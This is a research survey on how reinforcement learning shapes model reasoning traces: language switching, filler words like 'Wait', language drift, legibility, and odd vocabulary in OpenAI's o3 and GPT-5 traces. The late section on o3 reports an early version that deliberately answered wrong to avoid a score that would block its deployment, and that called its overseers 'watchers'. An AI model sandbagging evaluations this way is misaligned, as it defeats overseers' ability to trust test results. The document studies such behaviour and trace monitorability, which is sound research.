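To prevent the switch, the researchers added a reward proportional to the share of Ukrainian words. Llama then wrote 81.6% of its words in Ukrainian, but its accuracy was only 62.5%. Ordinary training had raised accuracy by 17.1 points to 70.9%, so the language reward reduced the gain by about half. A fixed bonus for traces mostly in Ukrainian reduced it by a similar amount, and discarding mostly English traces during training reduced it by about 40%.

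The drop in performance can be much smaller with other training. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for reasoning in English with rewards for reasoning in the language of the problem, using nine models and 11 languages. For languages seen in training, the average advantage of English was only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. It was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. The researchers gave the language reward only for correct answers, and trained a model to reason in a language only if that language already appeared in at least 2.5% of its traces, because training needs some examples to reinforce.

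*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding a model for reasoning in the right language barely lowered its accuracy. After SFT taught a Qwen model to reason in six languages, 99.4% of its traces on non-English problems were in the right language. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone reduced this to 8.7%, with an accuracy of 60.5%. When correct answers also received a bonus for reasoning in the right language, 99.8% of traces stayed in that language and accuracy was 60.1%.

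The SFT stage had itself lowered accuracy, from 76.2%. The model that reverted to English did not become more accurate than it was after SFT. It may have reverted because its non-English traces often fell into endless loops, while its English ones rarely did, and the reward penalised very long responses. Switching languages can therefore help a model finish a solution as well as get it right.

### Vestigial reasoning

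Some text in a trace may have accompanied success in the past but have no use now. This is called *vestigial reasoning*, by analogy with evolved organs that remain after losing their function.

For example, suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications, and the reward follows a hidden rule to approve Canadians and reject Americans. Early in training, the model might write about an applicant's steady income and approve the loan. If the applicant happens to be Canadian, the approval earns a reward, and training reinforces the remarks about income along with the decision. Over many applications, the model also learns to respond directly to nationality, without mentioning it in the trace.

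Once the model reliably follows the rule, remarks about income no longer affect the reward. Training then does little to remove them, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt succeeds. In one informal test of a model trained on a similar task, most decisions stayed the same when the model had to answer without writing a trace.

Useless text can survive training, as the example explains, but it doesn't always. The Qwen model that learned to write "Wait" from 512 traces lost the habit during reinforcement learning. A useless phrase is most likely to last if it is equally common in successful and unsuccessful traces, or if the model becomes reliable before training removes the phrase. A penalty on length would make training more likely to remove it.

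### Does the answer depend on the trace?

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) develops two measures of whether a reasoning trace contributes anything.

*Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) tests whether the model needs the trace to reach its answer. The researchers cut the trace off after *k* tokens, make the model answer, and record the probability *p*ₖ that it gives its original answer. They compare this with *p*_T, the probability after the full trace of *T* tokens, and average over all the cuts:

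CIR = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a trace has four tokens and the probability of the answer after each is 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.53 bits, so the CIR is (0.53 + 0.53 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.27. If the probability had been 0.9 throughout, the CIR would be 0, because the answer was already as likely at the start of the trace as at the end.

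*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) tests whether another reader can recover an answer from the trace. The researchers delete any statement of the answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The measure is lenient because a trace can score 1 with some steps missing.

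They used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task that required a series of matrix operations, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to general plans that omitted the intermediate results.

The researchers then trained the model to answer the same tasks without writing a trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, this version did about as well as the one that wrote traces. On the other tasks, the version that wrote traces scored about 18 percentage points higher. This comparison is stronger evidence than CIR alone, because it shows that the model could learn the first group of tasks without reasoning in text.

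A little SFT before reinforcement learning made a large difference. The researchers chose eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero and trained the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. After reinforcement learning, the approximate averages were:

| Traces used for SFT | CIR | SR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
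| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without SFT and reached roughly 50 to 63% with SFT on the larger sets of traces. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also generally raised both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate SR by repeating the question in its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces with paraphrases of the question removed, and the improvement remained.

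These results come from small models on tasks that they can sometimes solve without a trace. They also apply to whole traces, so they can't show which phrases matter. A high CIR could come entirely from three lines of arithmetic surrounded by empty phrases. Conversely, a trace that reaches the answer halfway and then checks it has a lower CIR than one that stops at the answer, even if its first half was essential.

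### What happens without "Wait"?

"Wait" is more common in traces that go wrong. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely different words were to start a paragraph in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. "Wait" averaged 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in wrong ones, while "Therefore" averaged 4.1% in correct traces and 1.6% in wrong ones. This doesn't mean that "Wait" causes mistakes, since *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that such words also become more frequent as problems get harder.

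The same word can serve different purposes within one trace. Hwang and colleagues interrupted traces at many points to measure how likely the model was to answer correctly at each one. This probability often jumped. "Wait" tended to introduce a new attempt or a correction before the jump, and another check of a settled answer after it.

Kou and colleagues tested more directly whether "wait" indicates that something has gone wrong. They gave a model the start of a correct solution, or a copy with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. For OLMo 3, the results were:

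| | After an error | After correct steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The researchers summarised each row with *d′*, a standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. *d′* rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so "wait" became a better sign of an error, even though the model also wrote it more often after correct steps. The researchers had predicted that "wait" would lose its meaning, but in this model it did not.

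A monitor still couldn't treat each "wait" as evidence of a mistake. If one step in ten contained an error, then at these rates about 21% of uses of the word would have followed an error before reinforcement learning and 24% after it.

Even a word that reliably signals an error may not help to correct it, which is why several groups have prevented models from writing such words. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and about thirty other words in two models that had learned from R1. They found mixed effects on the accuracy of a single attempt:

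| Test | 1.5B model, normal → blocked | 7B model, normal → blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 28.0% → 28.5% | 63.7% → 66.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 7.7% → 8.9% | 38.7% → 41.5% |
| AIME 2024 (hard mathematics) | 15.1% → 10.1% | 21.6% → 23.4% |
| GSM8K (easy mathematics) | 78.6% → 75.6% | 91.2% → 89.5% |

The models could still check and revise their work when these words were blocked. Blocking random words instead, as a control, gave lower accuracy in every case. The limit of 4,096 tokens per response probably favoured the models with the favoured words blocked, since a model that pauses less often is more likely to finish. The accuracy differences on AIME 2024 are particularly uncertain because it has only 30 problems.

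Two earlier experiments also found that such words were mostly dispensable. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that blocking a list of common reflection words made reasoning more efficient with an acceptable loss of performance. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), making words such as "wait", "maybe" and "but" less likely shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens with little loss of accuracy. Inserting a single "wait" also made further ones up to about 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions, so part of the repetition may come from the model continuing a pattern in its own text.

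*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) objects that blocking all reflection words can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy. The smaller model's mathematics results are consistent with this objection. "Wait" may help some models start a check they would otherwise skip, while a more capable model can start the same check with different words.

### Which phrases do any work?

The evidence for an effect on performance is strongest for choices larger than a phrase. Switching to English made some models more accurate, and the reasoning pattern a trace begins with affects its chance of success. In some tasks, the model also needs the trace as a whole to reach its answer.

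For individual phrases, the evidence is more limited:

| Feature | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait", as a sign of an error | Functional in OLMo 3 | It appears much more often after an error than after correct steps |
| "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", as a means of reaching the answer | Often replaceable, sometimes useful | Blocking them has small or mixed effects, with some losses in mathematics |
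| A consistent style of quotation mark in code | Decorative | Both styles do the same thing |
| "Let me double-check" and "To solve this problem" | Untested individually | Experiments have changed whole groups of words or whole traces |
| "Therefore" and "First" | Untested as causes | They are more common in correct traces, but this is only a correlation |
| Recurring mathematical strings, such as "*x* = *y* + 2" | Untested as stock phrases | Some must be real calculations, but others may be copied out of habit |

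The mathematical strings matter most for explaining uniformity, because they made up most of the new repetition that Zhang and colleagues found. To test whether one of these strings affects the answer, researchers would have to remove or change it before the model has settled on that answer, and compare the effect with that of changing an equally common string elsewhere in the trace. They would also have to check whether the model writes the same calculation in another form.

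## Can traces be uniform and still drift away from ordinary language?

Measures of uniformity compare a model's traces with one another, so they can't show whether the traces still resemble what a person would write. A model can repeat an odd phrase as regularly as an ordinary one. Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning pushes models towards odd language. Some argue that it allows unlimited language drift, others that it keeps a model unusually close to what it was before training. They can both be right, because drift from ordinary language is a different measure from distance to the original model.

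### Agents that stopped writing English

Researchers observed language drift before reasoning models existed. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) started with two programs that had learned from human translations. The first turned French into English, and the second turned that English into German. Lee and colleagues then trained the first program by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for how well the second could predict the correct German.

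The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. The English also became repetitive. The first program tended to send the same token over and over, so the researchers had to cap the length of its messages.

Other groups saw similar changes. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) trained agents from scratch, and the agents invented language-like codes out of abstract symbols. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes dialogue agents that slowly lose the grammar and meanings of human language when training rewards only success at the task. In all these cases a second program could learn the code, whereas a reasoning model's code only has to be usable by the model itself.

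### Distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give drift a formal definition. Let *P* be the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for a prompt *x*, and π the model's distribution. Language drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, averaged over prompts:

LD(π) = average over *x* of *D*(*P* ‖ π), where *D*(*P* ‖ π) = Σ *P*(*z*,*y*|*x*) ln [ *P*(*z*,*y*|*x*) / π(*z*,*y*|*x*) ]

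The sum runs over every trace *z* and answer *y*. Drift is the average, over what people write, of the logarithm of how many times more likely a person is to write it than the model is. It is 0 if the model matches people exactly, and grows without limit as the model's probability of writing something that people do write falls toward 0.

The order of *P* and π matters. Suppose people write "Wait" half the time and "Hold on" half the time, and use a certain nonsense word once in a million. Two models differ from them in different ways:

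| Model | "Wait" | "Hold on" | Nonsense word | *D*(people ‖ model) | *D*(model ‖ people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 0.99 | 0.01 | one in a million | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |
| Odd | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.11 nats | 1.06 nats |

By Sullivan and Koller's definition, the narrow model has drifted about 15 times as far as the odd one, although a reader would have no trouble following its traces. The definition counts uniformity itself as drift, even when every phrase is ordinary English, so a large value doesn't have to mean that a trace is hard to read.

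### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller first prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They treat a training run as any series of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls. For the proof, they imagine a model that always writes the trace people are least likely to write for a prompt, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. They mix a growing share of this model into the starting model. The reward never falls, but human-like traces become ever rarer. When the starting model makes up 1% of the mixture, those traces are about 100 times less likely than at first, which adds about 4.6 nats (ln 100) of drift. When it makes up one part in a million, the added drift is 13.8 nats.

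The imagined model is also perfectly uniform, since it writes a single trace for each prompt, so uniformity and extreme drift are compatible in principle. But the proof shows only that such a training run could exist. Real training reinforces traces that the model has sampled, and a model that learned from human text will almost never sample the trace people are least likely to write. Sullivan and Koller accept this, and say that RLVR allows drift but does not itself cause it.

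The second theorem sets a finite limit on drift under SFT, because the model must not get worse at predicting a fixed body of text, and the distance between that text and human language doesn't change. But the limit can be enormous, since it depends partly on the largest ratio between how likely people are to write a text and how likely it is in the training data. If the data come from a teacher that has drifted, the student can drift too. Sullivan and Koller also note that an SFT run can drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

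According to the third theorem, for any cap on drift there is a looser cap that allows a higher expected reward. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite and every finite cap excludes it.

### Does readable reasoning cost performance?

The third theorem is too weak to support Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that developers can't make traces more monitorable without harming performance. Their definition covers traces and answers together, and they concede that the drift the theorem requires could be entirely in the answers.

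Suppose that after any trace, people give the right answer 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time. A model writes exactly the traces people write but is right 99% of the time. Its drift is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01), or 0.14 nats. At 99.99% accuracy its drift is 0.60 nats, and at 100% it is infinite. To stay within a cap of 0.60 nats, this model would therefore have to get one answer in 10,000 wrong, even though its traces are as readable as a person's.

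Sullivan and Koller reply that on very hard tasks, most human traces are wrong. A model that gave right answers after wrong traces would have to be using the words in a new sense. This is a fair objection to such a model, but another model could write correct reasoning in plain language more often than people do. The definition would count that as drift, even though a monitor could still follow the reasoning.

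They have not yet tested the third theorem in training. They cite a loss of accuracy when DeepSeek-AI discouraged language mixing. However, they doubt that mixing is true drift, since bilingual people do it too.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of limiting drift on task performance depends on the method. When Lee, Cho and Kiela added a reward for plausible English, the English score recovered from 12.4 to between 21.6 and 25.1, and the German score also rose, from 24.5 to about 27. But plausible English can still have the wrong meaning. In their example, "2 elephants and 1 lion" might become "democracy is a political system". Adding a reward for matching a picture of the scene usually raised both scores further.

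Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to solve competition problems together with a frozen copy of its original self. The two took turns at random, word by word, so the trained model did best when the original could continue its reasoning. The researchers compared this with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO that penalised distance from the original:

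| Training | Solved at least once in 4 attempts, working alone | Original model's surprise per token (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 0.114 |
| GRPO, weak penalty | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| GRPO, strong penalty | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 0.118 |

The strong penalty reduced performance by about five percentage points. Tandem training made the traces almost as predictable to the original model with little or no loss, given standard errors of about two points. It also changed the stock phrases the model overused, from the headings, bold labels and horizontal rules favoured under ordinary GRPO to phrases that connect one step to the next. These figures measure distance from an earlier model rather than from people's language, but they are evidence that the performance lost by staying close to familiar language is not fixed.

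### Thirty small training runs

To look for drift, Sullivan and Koller trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K word problems. They trained each model five times with SFT on worked solutions and five times with RLVR using DAPO, with a different random seed for each run in a set of five. GSM8K is a simple dataset, but its problems are hard for base models, so it could stand in for a difficult new task.

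Nobody can compute the human distribution *P*, so the researchers measured legibility instead. They cut each trace off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave the truncated traces to three small chat models without the original question. The models had to guess the answer the trace was leading to, whether or not that answer was correct. This test can catch problems that a readability grade would miss. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a trace can be coherent line by line and still skip a step that only a strong model can fill in.

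The researchers then repeated the test with sibling runs as the readers, meaning the four other runs of the same model with the same training method. They also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, because SFT did better than RLVR on two models and worse on the third. A negative score means that RLVR traces were harder to read than SFT traces:

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
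| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to chat models, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility to chat models, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to sibling runs, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Legibility to sibling runs, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The scores are areas under a curve of differences across the ten cut-off points, not percentage points. Each step between cut-off points seems to count as one unit, since Qwen's +0.56 would be almost impossible to reach on a scale from 0 to 0.9. If so, Llama's −0.24 is a small average gap of about 3 percentage points.

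The traces did contribute to the answers. A model's probability of giving its final answer generally rose as the trace went on, and it fell when the researchers swapped in a trace from another problem.

### Is a new task the cause?

Sullivan and Koller think Qwen differs because the task was not new to it. Its base model already reached a correct answer on about 61% of the problems, but it usually then carried on with invented questions, and only its last answer counted. Learning to stop accounts for about two-thirds of its gain. The Llama and Gemma base models reached a correct answer on only 8% and 3% of the problems, so they had more to discover. According to the hypothesis, a model searching for new ways to reason will also find new ways to write, and a reward for answers does nothing to discourage them.

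The results fit this idea but can't establish it. The task was familiar to only one of the three models, Qwen, so any other peculiarity of Qwen could explain the contrast. Training the same model on one familiar and one unfamiliar task would be a better test.

The legibility scores also have other possible explanations. They compare RLVR with SFT, not with the starting model. SFT taught the models a textbook style that the chat models probably knew well, so the difference in scores may come from SFT making traces easier to read rather than from RLVR making them harder.

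The position of the answer also affects how well a reader can predict it from part of a trace. Suppose two traces each have ten sentences of equal length, and one reaches its final number in the sixth sentence and the other in the ninth. A reader who sees the first 70% of each will do better on the one that answers earlier, even if both are in plain English. In the published samples, RLVR traces often restate facts before calculating, which delays the answer. They also tend to repeat the answer in a closing sentence, which makes its first appearance earlier relative to the whole trace. The net effect is unclear, but cutting every trace just before its answer first appears would remove this effect.

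The sibling scores depend on how good the siblings are at mathematics. RLVR siblings were less accurate than SFT siblings for Llama and Gemma but more accurate for Qwen, and the sibling scores followed the same pattern. Comparing checkpoints of similar accuracy reduced Qwen's score by about a third but left clear gaps for the other two. Accuracy is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the researchers matched checkpoints on only 128 problems, few enough that chance alone can shift a score by several points.

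### RL's Razor

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model very little. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Performance on unrelated tests stayed almost the same with GRPO but fell substantially with SFT, for similar gains on the new task.

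They attribute the difference to where the training text comes from. A method that trained the model only on its own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used both correct and incorrect answers from outside the model behaved like SFT. In the simplified setting of their theorem, reinforcement learning converges on the fully correct model π with the lowest *D*(π ‖ starting model). Suppose 30% of a model's traces are correct and use "Wait", 10% are correct and use "Hold on", and the rest are wrong. The theorem predicts that training removes the wrong traces and keeps the 3 to 1 ratio between the correct ones, so the trained model uses "Wait" 75% of the time and "Hold on" 25%.

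*Sparse but Critical* supports the same conclusion. It found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept almost the same next-token probabilities at more than 83% of positions after DAPO, and more than 98% after a more restrictive form of GRPO. SFT changed many more positions. Where reinforcement learning did change the probabilities, it mostly shifted them among tokens that were already candidates.

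These findings don't rule out drift on new tasks, because the closest solution may still be far from the starting model. Qwen could gain most of its accuracy on GSM8K by learning to stop, whereas Llama and Gemma had no such nearby solution. Distance from the starting model is also different from distance from human language, since SFT on human solutions can move a model far from where it started but closer to how people write. The result may differ with another teacher. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), traces from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma student than in a Qwen one.

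The order of the two distributions also matters. As *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) notes, the razor puts the trained model first, while researchers often measure forgetting with the original model first, as Sullivan and Koller do with human language. Suppose a model starts with "Wait" at 90% and "Hold on" at 10%, then drops "Hold on". It has moved 0.11 nats by the razor's measure, but infinitely far when the original model comes first. A model can therefore stay close to the original by the razor's measure while losing much of its variety.

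### One idiom per run

The theorem behind the razor predicts that correct traces keep their original proportions, but in practice they become less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) offers an explanation. A right-or-wrong reward gives the same score to a model that repeats one correct trace and to a model that writes every correct trace in its original proportion. A penalty for moving away from the starting model favours the varied one, but only if the model can represent that mixture. If it can't, a weak penalty can drive it towards a few outputs.

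Dymetman demonstrates this with strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A string is correct if its first and last digits match, so 9 of the 27 are correct. The model chooses each digit using only the one before it, so it can't check the last digit against the first. Its easiest solution is to repeat a digit. With a fairly weak penalty, 97% of its output was 000, 111 or 222, and with a weaker one, 97% was 000 alone. The reward doesn't favour 000 over 111, so the convergence on 000 came from slight differences in the starting model's probabilities.

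Chance also affects phrasing in ordinary training. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that leaves chance out. The model starts with no preference among ways of expressing an answer, and reinforcement learning never gives it one. With real sampling, chance could make "Wait" more common in one run and "Hold on" more common in another.

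One run can therefore become very uniform while separate runs become uniform in different ways. Suppose five runs each settle on their own opening phrase and use it in every trace. The entropy of the opening is 0 within each run, but it is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, when the runs are pooled. The phrase only identifies which run produced the trace. Zhang and colleagues' measurements follow one run at a time, so they would show complete uniformity and miss the differences between the five runs. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar on a larger scale, where changing the pretraining mixture or the model size could change which format became dominant.

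This also fits the contrast between Sullivan and Koller's models. Qwen's runs began with a working method for solving the problems and may all have strengthened it, which would explain why they could read one another's traces so well. Llama and Gemma began with weaker habits, so their runs could more easily develop different ones. If that is right, a model from a sibling run could be a poor monitor even though it trained on the same problems. But the experiment did not measure uniformity within each run, so this explanation combines findings from separate studies.

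The sample traces suggest how uniform phrasing might drift from ordinary language. After RLVR, Llama begins sentence after sentence with "The number of" or "The total". In a problem about grooming a dog for $100, it writes that the dog costs $100, then correctly calculates the discounted price of the grooming. Gemma has to add Lily's 50 friends to Amy's 70. It writes that Lily has 50 + 50 = 100 friends, then adds 20 to get the right total of 120. The phrasing is regular and the arithmetic is correct, but some of the labels no longer match what the numbers refer to.

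Sullivan and Koller chose these examples as illustrations, and some of the oddities may be ordinary mistakes by small models. One of the SFT traces, for example, contains the error "10 − 15 = 5". The samples are also much easier to follow than the strangest reasoning from deployed models.

Larger models might diverge less from run to run. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. The models' predictions diverged partway through training, and only the larger models' predictions later converged again. Agreement was most reliable on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". Stock phrases consist largely of such words, so separate runs of a large model might share most of their stock phrases and differ more in the rarer words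 between those phrases.

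## What do the unusual words in deployed models' traces show?

The strangest published traces come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They include strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which are made of English words but mean nothing to a reader. Researchers agree that odd words were common in o3's traces, but disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces such text by default or o3's was a quirk of OpenAI's training. If it is the default, other models' traces should also become harder to read unless their developers intervene, and a very readable trace may be a sign that the developers have intervened.

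### Counting o3's odd words

OpenAI shows users only a summary of o3's reasoning, so outsiders have seen little of the trace itself. The main exception was a joint project with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo had limited access to the traces of o3 and the smaller o4-mini during the project, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). The project was about training models not to deceive, but the resulting paper, by Schoen and colleagues (2025), has an appendix on unusual words.

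Schoen and colleagues compared word frequencies in the traces with those in a 2017 collection of web text. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in the traces. Only a word that is rare in the web text can reach such a ratio. At 60,000 times the frequency, a word that occurs once in ten million words of web text would occur six times in every thousand words of the traces.

o3 used the odd words more often when answering GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than in the deception tests, so the words are not specific to scheming. They also became more common during capabilities training, the stage of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems. The frequency of one of them, "autop", rose considerably from near zero. The model seems to use it loosely for the software that runs or scores a test, as in "autop-run".

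OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines a version of o3 from late in capabilities training, before any safety training. The model's reasoning traces are in clipped, odd English that a reader can roughly follow. They often use "Myself" for "I", as in "Myself want to pass". They also include a worry that people "can inspect vantage of conversation" and a remark about the model's reward that is interrupted by "(makes illusions)".

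It also repeatedly mentioned Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR had noticed GPT-5 wrongly attributing tests to Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" across five alignment tests, up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens. They suspect that the model uses the name for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. If so, it may not be mistaken about who wrote the test.

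Word counts pick out conspicuous words like "disclaim", but they easily miss a familiar word with a new meaning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many traces by hand to discover, for instance, that "watchers" had come to mean whoever was overseeing the model.

### Reading one excerpt

Schoen gives a longer example in the online discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*. The same early version of o3 had to answer science questions after learning that a high score would block its deployment. It reasoned that the testers could not distinguish a cunning model that failed on purpose from one that knew no physics. Then it wrote, "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". It concluded that a model like itself would normally do well, so the test must be meant to detect whether it was cunning enough to fail on purpose, and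 it gave wrong answers.

The phrase "overshadow parted illusions" appears where a person might write "here's the catch". Removing it doesn't change the argument for a reader, but the model may still have used it in some way.

The rest of the excerpt is not safe to take at face value either. Schoen thinks these traces wander so much, and depend so heavily on the model's own vocabulary, that they fit several incompatible explanations of its actions. The researchers intervened on this early version's reasoning, but it remained unclear whether the wish to show cunning had caused the wrong answers.

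### OpenAI's later models

METR published a GPT-5 trace about writing training code, in which "Now overshadow." and "Now sedation." appear among sensible lines such as "Let's craft code step by step." In places, the trace has only stray quotation marks where words should be. METR chose this trace because it was strange. METR's excerpts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later programming model, look very similar and contain "marinade" and "illusions", which also appear in traces from o3 and GPT-5.

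In early 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reported Apollo's finding that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop. Counting non-Latin tokens can't show whether o3's vocabulary persisted, because "overshadow" is in Latin script, and it would also miss French or Spanish words.

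OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card compares a few traces from the newest models. In one comparison, three models were given a physics question and told to alternate upper- and lower-case letters while reasoning. GPT-5.5 dropped small words ("We need answer multiple choice"). GPT-5.6 Sol was even terser and soon switched to symbols. Astra wrote complete sentences in alternating case. All three answered correctly, and none used o3's odd words, which are also missing from two published traces by GPT-5.2. OpenAI chose the Astra examples to show how well the models follow strange instructions, so they are weak evidence of how the models normally write.

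### Legibility across fourteen models

The dispute is harder to settle because o3 is neither clearly unique nor clearly typical. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compares 14 models and suggests that o3 is not the only one with unusual traces. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces, then gave coherent final answers. On a scale where higher scores mean less legible text, R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78, while smaller models trained on R1's traces scored about 3.3. Claude models were notably more legible.

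Jose also found that larger models tended to write less legible traces than smaller ones trained the same way, and that traces became less legible as questions got harder. The effect of difficulty may partly explain why Emmons and colleagues found much higher legibility, since they graded only solved problems and a model may write a messier trace when it is failing.

Jose tested whether the illegible text mattered by cutting traces off at a legibility threshold and making the model continue from there. Accuracy fell by 53%, so the removed text had been helping. What helped may have been the odd words, the sensible steps among them, or only the extra computation that more tokens allow. Replacing the illegible passages with the same number of neutral tokens would test the last possibility. Rewriting them in plain English would test whether the wording mattered or only the content.

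### The case for drift by default

Some researchers, including people who have read a lot of o3's raw reasoning, think that traces drift away from ordinary language unless something in training prevents it. They expect the result to be more like a person's private notes, where familiar words acquire uses that nobody else can follow, than a wholly new language. Length penalties could make this worse by encouraging compression.

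The best evidence is that unusual language appears in reasoning traces from more than one company's models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages, and to counter this in R1, DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning and a reward for keeping to one language. Meta reported that gibberish in a coding model usually earned lower rewards and became rarer early in reinforcement learning. It could increase again later, when a few gibberish traces succeeded and training reinforced them. Odd words also became more common in OpenAI's o3 as capabilities training went on.

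If reasoning traces drift from ordinary English by default, tidy English in a new model's traces is a reason to ask whether its developer trained on them. Readers who take the tidiness as a sign of better engineering could miss a practice that makes traces less trustworthy.

The weakness of this position is that it fits almost any observation. Illegible traces count as evidence for it, and legible ones may result from training that the developer hasn't disclosed. Its supporters have cited R1's illegible traces as evidence of drift and attributed its legible ones to DeepSeek's countermeasures. Jose's scores weaken the second claim, because R1 was only slightly more legible than R1-Zero.

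### The case for human shorthand

Odd text can also come from imitating people. DeepSeek V3.2 is a good test because its developers penalised long traces, so one could expect it to invent a compact code. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, its traces do become terser as they go on. The model drops forms of "to be", omits spaces after commas, abbreviates the animals' names, and sometimes switches to Chinese for a word or two.

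The abbreviations look efficient, but a model pays for tokens, not letters:

| Full form | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |
| A later passage, with names written out | 89 | The same passage, as the model wrote it | 92 |

The shorthand made the passage about 3% longer. This is hard to explain if training optimised the abbreviations to reduce length, but it is expected if the model was copying how people shorten words in notes.

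Some of the Chinese in the traces supports the same conclusion. In one trace, the model wrote 也不知到, a mistake for 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The characters 到 and 道 are both pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese by sound can easily pick the wrong one. The model probably learned the error from text that people typed.

This is persuasive evidence about where the abbreviations came from, but a weaker reason to expect traces to stay readable. A style can start as human shorthand and change later, and it can drift without saving tokens, simply because the reward doesn't depend on wording. The argument also doesn't explain o3's phrasing, since people in a hurry do write "Dg" for "Dog" but not "overshadow parted illusions".

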